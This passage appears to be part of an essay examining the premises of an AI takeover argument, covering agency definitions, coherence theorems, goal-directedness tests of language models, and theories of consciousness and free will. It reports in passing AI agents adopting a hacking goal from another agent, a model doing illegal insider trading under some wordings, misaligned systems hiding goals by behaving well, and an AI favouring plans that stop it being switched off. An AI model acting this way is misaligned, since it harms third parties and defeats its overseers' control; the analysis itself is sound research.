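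van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of it, and that existing systems are at best "decoys". To the objection that these systems already perform well, they answer that the performance cannot scale up as situations become more complex.

The conclusion depends on a premise about the distribution D. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D stands for two different things. In the story about Dr. Ingenia it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The theorem therefore establishes that no fast method can learn every such distribution, and computer scientists have accepted something close to that since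 the 1980s. The headline claim of the paper Guerzhoy criticises is that no fast method can learn the distribution of human behaviour. To get from the theorem to that claim, one would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

Guerzhoy shows the gap by substitution. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so every step remains valid if one replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. Yet neural networks learned to label those photographs years ago. One could even substitute telling dark pictures from bright ones, which is clearly tractable. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey a grammar. A learning method that suits this structure may succeed, as networks designed for images did with photographs.

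van Rooij and colleagues have two points in their defence. The first is that the proof does not allow all distributions, only those that a fast program can generate. Guerzhoy replies that this still lets in distributions with no resemblance to anything people do, for example one in which the behaviour is a cryptographic scrambling of the situation. They also say that by giving Dr. Ingenia perfect data and unlimited choice of methods they have made her problem easier than the real one, so that the real one must be at least as hard. This would be a good argument if they had changed nothing else. But they also require her method to work on every distribution, and that makes her problem harder.

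One way to repair the proof might be to argue that people can follow any algorithm, including scrambling algorithms, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts after all. Guerzhoy doubts this would work. People's working memory is small, so they would need pen and paper, and the learning problem may become easy once the written steps are in the data. A proper repair would also need an exact mathematical description of the distribution of human behaviour, which nobody has. This is the bridge premise again, now missing from an argument against strong AI. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

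Even a repaired theorem would cover only systems that learn by imitating people. A program can also learn chess by playing against itself, or mathematics by having a proof checker accept or reject its attempts, and its success then doesn't depend on doing what a human would have done. Van Rooij and colleagues, as cognitive scientists, care whether a machine resembles a mind because they want to use machines to explain minds. The takeover argument depends only on what the machine can do, so a decoy that could outplan and outprogram everyone would still be a strong AI.

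## Agency: when a system counts as having goals

Premise 2 of the takeover argument is that a strong AI will choose its actions much as an expected utility maximiser does, and premise 3 is that its utilities will favour gaining control. Read literally, premise 2 is true of everything. Bales explains in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that you can describe any system as a maximiser by assigning positive utility to whatever it does and zero to everything else. A rock lying in a field maximises a utility function that rewards lying in that field. Abel, Barreto and colleagues, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, which you could describe as its goal. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any system, since it makes every behaviour optimal.

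The claim that a system has goals is therefore uninformative until someone restricts which goals count or specifies what evidence would show that the system is pursuing one.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tied the attribution of goals to prediction. From the physical stance, you predict a system by applying the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the intentional stance, you predict it "by treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires (Dennett, quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, *Agents and Devices*, 2018). Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. For the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win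 at Go" is short and useful. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

This makes it less important whether software can "really" have goals. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and they got it from another AI agent, not a human. A defender would probably have done better to ask what the agents would try next than to study their weights. Whether the agents consciously intended anything is a separate question.

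Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. In their terms, a device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent is a goal together with a policy that usually takes the best action towards it. An observer gives the two kinds of description equal probability at the start, watches the system, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent given behaviour) = P(behaviour given agent) / [P(behaviour given agent) + P(behaviour given device)]

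Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons.

| What the triangle does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device, by hundreds of millions to one |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 900 to one |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent, by about 100,000 to one |
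| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device, with 92% probability |

The clumsy route still counts as an agent's because the difficulty of reaching that balloon makes up for the wasted steps. The random walk shows a limitation of the method, which has to favour one of the two descriptions even when neither fits well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also builds on Dennett, but its score depends on how well a utility function predicts the system's behaviour.

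### Acting differently in a different world

A method that looks only at what a system actually does may count a rock as an agent if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock is optimal for stopping the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to Orseau and colleagues and proposes a causal definition instead, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

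Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it chooses left, with probability 30%. The experimenters then change the odds so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, which swaps the two probabilities. After enough trials to notice the change, the mouse starts going left.

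Experiments like this can also separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Such a test would be very useful for premise 3, because it would show whether an AI wants control and, if so, whether as a means or as an end. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the agents, decisions and goals correctly, but the proof assumes that every agent maximises expected utility in every situation, including the altered ones, so it can't be used to establish premise 2. The experimenters must also be able to change each mechanism and make the agent aware of the change, which is much harder to do with control of the world than with cheese.

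A thermostat fails the causal test on its own. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its designers passes. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy, which no longer changes, generally isn't. A language model's weights also stay fixed while people use it, but many such models will change their plans if told that a command now has a different effect, and to that extent they adapt as the definition requires.

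### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that, under any definition, whether a system counts as an agent depends on prior choices about how to describe it. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Applying each condition requires a decision by the observer, such as whether a stick is part of the person feeling the way with it, or whether a thermostat is adaptive because its output changes with the temperature or not adaptive because it always follows the same rule. They call the whole set of such decisions a reference frame, and conclude that agency can only be measured relative to one. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Kenton and colleagues had already conceded part of the point, since whether their procedure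 labels a variable as a decision or as a goal can depend on which other variables are in the model.

| Definition | Thermostat | AlphaGo's trained policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises some utility function | Yes, like everything | Yes, like everything |
| Dennett: treating it as rational helps to predict it | Barely | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues: the agent description beats the device description | Close to a tie | Yes |
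| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt if its actions had different effects | Not alone, but yes with its designers | Not alone, but yes with its training process |
| Abel and colleagues: agency relative to a frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

AlphaGo's network, which is much more like a strong AI than a thermostat is, counts as an agent under some of these definitions but not others. A proof that every strong AI of some kind is an agent would therefore have to specify a definition of "agent".

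*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not an objective feature of a system. This doesn't seem to follow. Speed is also relative to a frame, and physicists make exact, objective statements about it once they have specified the frame. Choosing a frame in which a car is at rest doesn't prevent it from hitting a pedestrian. Abel and colleagues say that the choice of frame is arbitrary, which is less clear. They mention that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain, and that is a good reason to prefer one frame to another when trying to foresee what an AI will do.

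### The argument from coherence

Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky inspired an argument that would support premise 2 directly, because it concludes that any sufficiently capable AI will behave as an expected utility maximiser. It builds on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The theorem has four axioms:

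- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance p of A (and otherwise C) to the same chance p of B (and otherwise C).

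An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can construct the utilities by giving the best outcome, say a holiday, a utility of 1 and the worst, nothing, a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a book and a 30% chance of the holiday, the book has a utility of 0.3. Continuity ensures that every outcome has such a percentage. Independence lets us replace the book with that 30% chance in any larger lottery. Every lottery then reduces to an overall chance of the holiday, which is its expected utility.

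The theorem doesn't require anyone to satisfy the axioms, so the argument needs a reason why an AI would. The usual reason is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple and trades it for a banana, then a carrot, then an apple again. It now has the apple it started with and three pennies fewer. After a thousand rounds it has lost 3,000 pennies and gained nothing. The argument then goes:

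1. An agent that violates the axioms is open to exploitation of this kind.
2. Developers, competition and the AI systems that help to build new ones will remove such weaknesses from a highly capable AI.
3. So a highly capable AI will satisfy the axioms and behave as an expected utility maximiser.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) constructed money pumps to exploit language models with intransitive preferences. They also constructed Dutch books, which are combinations of bets that guarantee a loss for anyone with incoherent probabilities.

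### Where the argument fails

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argued against step 1 in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley points out that exploitation doesn't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Money-pump arguments are needed to connect the two, and they rely on assumptions that may be false.

The main target is completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If the dollar makes no difference, the agent has what EJT calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness. Someone could try to exploit this by letting it swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which would leave it a dollar worse off. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps.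 It can keep the album by following the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. EJT shows that this rule protects the agent against every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against this agent either.

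*Let's look for coherence theorems* later stated the general claim more precisely and proved it false. An agent can avoid strategies that are worse than some alternative without maximising expected utility.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour. This has some merit, since an onlooker who sees the agent give up the egg and a dollar for the album, and then refuse the egg, could conclude that it prefers the album. But the same agent, starting with the album and a dollar, might have swapped them for the egg and then refused the album. No single ranking of eggs and albums fits both histories. The onlooker could make the utility depend on the history of offers, but then some utility function would fit any behaviour.

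Bales's own objection to step 1 is that nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of some outcome, and the same amount to avoid a chance a billion times smaller, which may be unwise but doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales objects to step 2 by pointing out that successful institutions can be exploitable. Suppose that on a three-person company board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. By majority vote, the board has circular preferences: it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies in competitive markets still decide this way, presumably because nobody runs money pumps on boards or because voting has other advantages. Avoiding every possible money pump also takes computation that an AI could use for something else, such as learning not to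 fall for fraud. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* has a good reply to the point about computation: if a superior AI has circular preferences only where avoiding them is too hard to compute, humans won't be able to find them either, so for our purposes the AI might as well be coherent.

That reply doesn't help with Bales's last objection, that the conclusion is uninformative. Even the agent with the fruit could be a maximiser if it prefers a banana to an apple at noon, a carrot to a banana at one o'clock, and an apple to a carrot at two o'clock. We can rule this out only by assuming that the agent cares about fruit and not about the time of day. Any useful version of the argument needs an assumption of this kind about what the AI values, but the argument was supposed to work without one.

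AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced AI need not be coherent but will face some pressure towards coherence. Bales accepts a similar claim, especially for situations that an AI often meets and in which somebody is likely to exploit it. This weaker claim gives some support to premise 2 but none to premise 3. An AI could satisfy all four axioms whether it ranks outcomes purely by how closely it followed its operators' instructions or by how much of the world it controls.

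### What a capable agent must know

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) applies to every sufficiently capable agent and doesn't assume that the agent is rational. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the probabilities of moving between them never change, and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent is a policy that takes a goal as an input, and it can see which state it is in. A goal can be to reach a certain state, to complete a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or to complete any one of several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so an agent with δ = 0 does as well as possible.

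Let P be the true probability that a given action in one state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see the agent's choices for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof gets this estimate by making the agent choose between incompatible sub-goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. You give the agent the goal "either the door opens at most k times in 100 pulls, or it opens more than k times", and its first move commits it to one of these. A perfect agent will choose "more than k" when k is 69 or less and "at most k" when k is 70 or more. You can estimate the 70% from the value of k at which its choice switches, without pulling the lever yourself.

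If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals, and about 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,001. With 10,001 sub-goals, even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals P to within about 0.022. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such bound holds for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, although the theorem doesn't cover such agents.

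The result concerns the agent's information about the world, not its final goals, which are inputs. Planning combines a model of the world with a goal to get a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to infer a goal. Richens and colleagues use a policy and a set of goals to infer a model. Their agent will steer towards whichever state somebody names, so the theorem doesn't establish what the agent would pursue if nobody named one. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in the model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. It also covers only environments that the agent can observe completely.

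For the takeover argument, this makes it more plausible that an AI capable of long and varied tasks would know what its actions lead to, including actions that would give it control. It also gives some support to sceptics such as Landgrebe and Smith, because, as Richens and colleagues note, if nobody can learn an adequate model of some domain, no agent can have guaranteed competence at long tasks there. But we can't tell from the theorem which parts of the real world are like that.

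### Testing language models

Whether an actual AI behaves as a maximiser is an empirical question, and Andrews proposes to answer it with theorems that apply to a finite list of choices. Suppose apples cost $1 and bananas $2 on Monday, and a model spends $10 on two apples and four bananas. It could have bought four apples and two bananas for $8. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it spends $10 on four apples and two bananas, when Monday's basket would have cost $8. No utility function that depends only on the fruit, and prefers more fruit to less, can explain both purchases. The model can fail this test only because the function is restricted to fruit. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat gives the exact condition for such a function to exist, for any finite number of purchases, so a model that meets it has passed every test of this kind that the data allow.

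Andrews reports a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on a common index of consistency. A perfect score is 1, and the fruit example scores 0.8. GPT-3.5 scored higher than human subjects, but the choices involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

Moral choices are less consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on twelve sets of scenarios each. A model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 cases, but the model followed that ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every comparison in only 8 cases. No model's choices fitted a single ranking in all twelve sets.

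Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more coherent. According to Andrews, Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a harder test, varying the statements to see whether a model's preferences carried over to new cases, and found less coherence than earlier work had. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. Reasoning before answering seemed to matter more than size. Newer models have since overtaken both, so these scores are a poor guide to the best current systems.

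*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that rewording a scenario can change how often a model engages in illegal insider trading by up to 88.7 percentage points. Such a model fits premise 2 poorly, but that offers little reassurance because its operators can't foresee every wording it will meet. Its beliefs may be equally unstable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes testing whether a model acts as if it holds a belief about a yes-or-no question by checking whether a single number for that belief is enough to predict its responses to many different prompts.

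A coherent model may still not use its capabilities fully. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. It estimates a model's capabilities from subtasks, then checks whether the model applies them in the full task. Most models did not fully do so, especially when they had to gather information. The test separates effort from ability, but the goal comes from outside the model, as it does in the world-model theorem.

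Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They could decode a rough map of the model's position and the goal's location from its internal activity, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map.

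Arghal and colleagues say such internal evidence is useful because a system with misaligned goals might behave well whenever that served those goals, so behaviour alone may not reveal them. Their method is promising, but they knew what to look for because they had put the goal square on the grid themselves. With a strong AI, researchers would not know the final goal, and they do not yet have an agreed definition of a goal that they could use to decide what to decode.

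## Consciousness and free will: whether the takeover claim needs them, and what has been proved about them

Neither consciousness nor free will appears in the five premises of the takeover argument, so anyone who thinks takeover requires them has to show which premise would fail without them. The definitions of agency that researchers have tried out on thermostats and Go programs don't require a system to feel anything or have free will either. Many people still find it hard to imagine a machine setting out to take over the world unless it has both. In everyday speech, wanting something involves feeling drawn to it, and rebelling involves a choice.

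Consciousness here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A being has it if there is "something it is like" to be that being, a phrase that Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* quotes from a recent study. Seeing red, having a toothache and feeling afraid are clear examples, but growing a fingernail is not.

### Searle on motivation

John Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books in October 2014. Bostrom had warned that machines far more capable than humans might destroy us. Searle answered that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", as quoted in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014), and that computers rising up on their own are therefore no real danger. His argument goes roughly like this:

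1. Some things exist whatever anyone thinks about them, while others exist only relative to an observer.
2. Computation is relative to an observer. A machine that turns 2 and 2 into 4 is adding only because people read its states as numbers.
3. Real motivation does not depend on an observer, and it requires consciousness.
4. A computer only computes, so it has no real motivation.
5. So it will not set out to destroy anyone.

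The website COVE describes the first two steps in *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)*. According to Levine's summary in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, the conclusion is that computers endanger us only if people misuse them, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactors.

Searle grants, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom*, that nobody need care whether a computer is conscious if it can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess. But if we are worried about a malicious superintelligence, he says, it matters that "the malicious motivation should be real".

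It's not clear why a lack of consciousness or real motivation would matter. A chess engine doesn't want to win and feels nothing when it loses its queen, but it searches for moves that lead to checkmate and beats even the best human players. Similarly, if a program searches for plans that score well on some measure, and plans score better when nobody can switch the program off, it will tend to pick plans that keep it running, with or without malice. Premise 3 of the takeover argument requires only this pattern of choice. Another passage quoted in *Searle vs Bostrom* argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

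The argument still fails with step 2. Even if certain voltages mean "bishop takes knight" only because we interpret them that way, they drive the robot arm that moves the bishop, and they would do so if everyone forgot the rules of chess. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, a research institute that shares Bostrom's worry, credits Searle with exposing important ambiguities in our concepts of mind but says he scarcely engages with Bostrom's ideas.

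"The AI wants control" may be false of every computer in Searle's sense of "wants" but true of some in the sense that premise 3 requires. People who confuse the two senses may expect an AI to hold grudges, get bored or gloat, and may feel reassured when it doesn't.

Consciousness also matters morally. If a strong AI can suffer, then deleting it, or running a million copies of it to do miserable work, may wrong it. The book draft *AI and Consciousness* says of the whole question of AI consciousness that "all is fog". The philosophers Babic and Wilson argue that we cannot now establish whether AI systems of the current kind are conscious, and probably won't be able to in the foreseeable future.

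Finally, consciousness might affect behaviour. Interactionist dualists believe that the mind is distinct from matter and changes what matter does. The blogger jacktlab, in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, says that the best evidence for this would be neurons firing, or bits flipping, in ways that ordinary physics cannot explain. Penrose's idea that conscious understanding goes beyond all computation would also mean that consciousness affects what a mind can do. If a strong AI needs some ability that depends on consciousness, and computers can't be conscious, then premise 1 fails and Searle is right that we are safe, though for a different reason. But then there should be tasks that computers persistently fail at, and the list of candidate tasks has become much shorter.

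### The free will theorem

The takeover argument requires that an AI select one option over others, but not that it could have selected differently in exactly the same circumstances. A common argument about free will, parallel to Searle's, is that a computer can't choose to rebel because it only does what it is programmed to do. But a chess engine also only does what it is programmed to do, and it beats its programmers, who can't foresee its moves.

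A famous theorem about free will shows what can happen to an everyday concept when mathematicians make it exact. John Conway and Simon Kochen proved, roughly, that if human experimenters have free will, then elementary particles have some too. They published a first version and then strengthened it in *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2008).

The theorem concerns spin, a property that physicists can measure along any direction in space. For particles of a certain type, called spin 1, the square of the result is always 0 or 1. There are three axioms:

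- SPIN: if you measure the squared spin of such a particle in three perpendicular directions, you get two 1s and one 0, in some order.
- TWIN: physicists can prepare two such particles so that measurements along the same direction always agree, however far apart the particles are.
- MIN: suppose experimenters A and B measure twin particles so far apart that no light signal can pass between the two events. B can freely choose any of 33 particular directions, and the response of A's particle doesn't depend on that choice. A can freely choose any of 40 particular perpendicular triples, and the response of B's particle doesn't depend on that choice.

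SPIN and TWIN are predictions of quantum mechanics. Conway and Kochen base MIN on relativity. In relativity, some observers see A's measurement happen first and others see B's happen first. If B's choice affected A's particle, some observers would see an effect before its cause.

Conway and Kochen call a choice "free" if it is not a function of the past, meaning that the entire history of the universe up to that point leaves more than one choice open.

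To prove the theorem, suppose that the particles' responses are functions of the past and of the measurements the experimenters choose. MIN implies that the response of B's particle doesn't depend on what A does. So a fixed rule θ must give an answer, 0 or 1, for each of the 33 directions B might pick. TWIN implies that A's results must agree with θ, since B might have measured along any of the same directions. SPIN implies that every perpendicular triple must get two 1s and one 0, so two perpendicular directions can never both get 0.

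But no such rule exists. Kochen and Ernst Specker proved this in 1967 for a larger set of directions, and Asher Peres later found the 33. The proof assigns values to a few directions and follows the consequences until two different triples each contain two 1s, so the remaining direction in each must get 0. But those two directions are perpendicular, so they cannot both get 0. *Quantum Mechanics* (2010) counts about 10²⁹ ways to assign outcomes to all the experiments that A and B might do, all of which violate SPIN or TWIN. So the particles' responses are not functions of the past, and are "free" in the same sense as the experimenters' choices.

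The theorem does not refute determinism, the view that the past fixes everything that happens. *Constraints on determinism* (2014) restates it as a contradiction between four assumptions: determinism, the experimenters' freedom, the independence of each particle from the distant experimenter's setting, and the experimental results. A determinist can reject the experimenters' freedom and hold that the directions A and B would choose were already settled at the beginning of time. Conway and Kochen admit that this position is consistent, but say there is no longer any evidence for determinism.

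### Why compatibilists are unmoved

Compatibilists think that people can have free will even if determinism is true. In a common version of the view, you act freely if you act on your own reasons, nobody forces you, and you would have acted differently if your reasons had been different. If an honest official turns down a bribe, a compatibilist can call her refusal free even though everyone who knows her could have predicted it. The response of a spin 1 particle isn't free in this sense, because a particle has no reasons. Independence from the past is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for free will as compatibilists understand it.

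Conway and Kochen call compatibilism "unnecessary", since physics no longer gives us a deterministic world to reconcile free will with. This misses the point, because compatibilism is a claim about what free will is and could be correct in any kind of world. They also deny that the particles' behaviour is merely random, because twinned particles respond in a coordinated way that coin tosses can't reproduce. That is true, but a coordinated response isn't an action done for a reason either. They concede that nobody can yet explain how the free decisions of particles are connected with those of people.

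In Carnap's terms, Conway and Kochen's concept of free will is exact and fruitful but not very similar to the ordinary one. It also doesn't help predict what an AI will do. If a strong AI breaks ties between equally good plans with an ordinary random number program, its choices are functions of the past. Replacing the program with a device that measures spin 1 particles would make some of those choices free in Conway and Kochen's sense, but it would not make the AI any more or less dangerous.

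### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is an attempt to do for consciousness what Conway and Kochen did for freedom. It starts with features that every experience supposedly has, and turns each into a requirement on the physical system that has the experience. In the 2014 version that Aaronson quotes in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the physical requirements are:

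- Existence: the system makes a difference to itself, by affecting the probabilities of its own past and future states.
- Composition: it consists of parts that each have causal power.
- Information: its parts together specify one particular structure of causes and effects.
- Integration: that structure can't be decomposed into independent components.
- Exclusion: there is only one such structure at a time over the same parts.

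The theory then measures the amount of consciousness by a number called Φ (phi), which has several definitions. In an early one, you cut the system into two parts, A and B, set A's present state at random while holding B's fixed, and measure in bits how much B's next state varies. You do the same in the other direction and add the two numbers. Φ is the total for the cut at which, after adjusting for the sizes of the parts, they depend on each other least.

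In a system of two on/off switches where each copies the other's last position, randomising either switch makes the other vary by one bit, so Φ is 2. If each switch keeps its own position instead, neither affects the other and Φ is 0.

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a counterexample to integrated information theory in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He considers a system that stores n numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Changing one coefficient changes every value. CD and DVD players use this kind of calculation to correct errors. After a small modification to avoid an ambiguity in the definition, Φ equals half of all the information in the system.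 With n around 10¹⁴, Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for the human brain.

Tononi accepted the conclusion in a 14-page reply, and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. An XOR gate is a simple electronic component that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. According to Aaronson, the grid's Φ grows without limit, roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so a grid with a hundred times as many gates has about ten times the Φ. But gates arranged in a single line have a tiny Φ no matter how many there are.

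Tononi defended this by pointing out that common sense has often been wrong, for example about whether the Sun goes round the Earth. Aaronson answered that we can overrule common sense about consciousness only once we agree on what the word refers to, and that we settle this through clear cases. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, we would throw away the thermometer, because boiling water and ice are part of what we mean by hot and cold. Aaronson's argument explicitly assumes that humans have more consciousness than DVD players, whatever consciousness is.

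Tononi also relies on clear cases when they support his theory. He counts the theory's assignment of little consciousness to the cerebellum as a success, because this part of the brain has some 69 billion neurons but can be removed with little effect on our experience. But as Aaronson notes, the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that we never hear about. If we can dismiss that possibility as implausible, we can also dismiss the claim that the grid is conscious.

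Aaronson's other complaint is, in effect, that he finds no derivation of Φ in the five requirements. A different formula could satisfy them equally well, and Tononi has changed the formula several times.

 Requirements stated in words do not pick out one formula until somebody adds further assumptions.

For the takeover question, it matters that a high Φ is neither necessary nor sufficient for capability. An enormous grid of XOR gates has a huge Φ but can do nothing of interest. A language model computes each word in a single forward pass without loops, and Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, reports that its integrated information is provably zero. Under the theory, even a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would not be conscious. A strong AI running on such a computer could therefore plan better than any person while having almost no Φ.

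### Testing a theory of consciousness

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, give less weight to counterexamples like the grid. They say a strange prediction can't settle by itself whether a theory is right, because we have to compare it with independent evidence about what the system experiences. Scientists get that evidence from reports and behaviour. For example, a theory might predict from a brain scan that someone is seeing a cat, and the experimenter then asks the person what they see.

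Kleiner and Hoel prove that this method creates a problem if a system's internal workings can vary freely without changing its reports and the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions.

1. Take any report, such as "I see a cat", and a system that gives it. From the system's internal workings, the theory predicts some experience.
2. Some other internal workings would lead the theory to an incompatible prediction. By assumption, a system with those workings could give the same report.
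3. The experimenter draws the same conclusion from the same report, and this can match at most one of the two predictions.

So for every possible report there is a mismatch somewhere. They conclude that either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong. Tying the predictions so closely to the reports that the two can never differ would avoid the mismatch, but then no experiment could count against the theory. A behaviourist might do this by saying that being conscious just is behaving as if one were.

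In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) claims to prove that the necessary substitutes don't exist for a broad class of functionalist theories, which define mental states by what they do. Hoel replies to objections of this type that a theory whose predictions always change along with the reports has merely become untestable.

Step 3 seems to me the weak point would be a fair summary of a simpler objection.

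It assumes that the same words justify the same conclusion, whoever or whatever produces them. But doctors take "I'm in pain" seriously from a patient and not from a tape recorder, because they know something about how each produces the sound. If experimenters may use such knowledge too, a mismatch in a specially built substitute doesn't necessarily count against the theory.

### An argument that language models are not conscious

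Hoel applies the dilemma to language models. The argument covers a basic model after training, such as the original GPT-4, whose weights no longer change:

1. A very wide network with a single hidden layer can imitate the model's outputs as closely as desired. A lookup table, which lists the right output for every possible input, can imitate the network.
2. The table does nothing except pair inputs with outputs. A theory that calls it conscious must be relying on those pairs alone, so its predictions can never differ from what experimenters infer from the outputs. Hoel calls such theories trivial and assumes that they are false.
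3. A true theory that calls the language model conscious must therefore rely on something that the model has and the table lacks, such as its many layers.
4. But the model and the table have the same outputs, so experimenters will infer the same about both. A theory that treats them differently faces a mismatch and is false.

It follows that no acceptable theory calls the language model conscious, and Hoel concludes that it isn't.

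Hoel thinks his argument doesn't apply to humans, because they never stop learning. If you ask a person the same question twice, the first time changes the person, and a fixed table can't reproduce that change. A language model seems to remember a conversation only because the software feeds it the whole transcript again at every turn. Hoel leaves open whether models are conscious during training, and whether a future model that keeps learning could be conscious.

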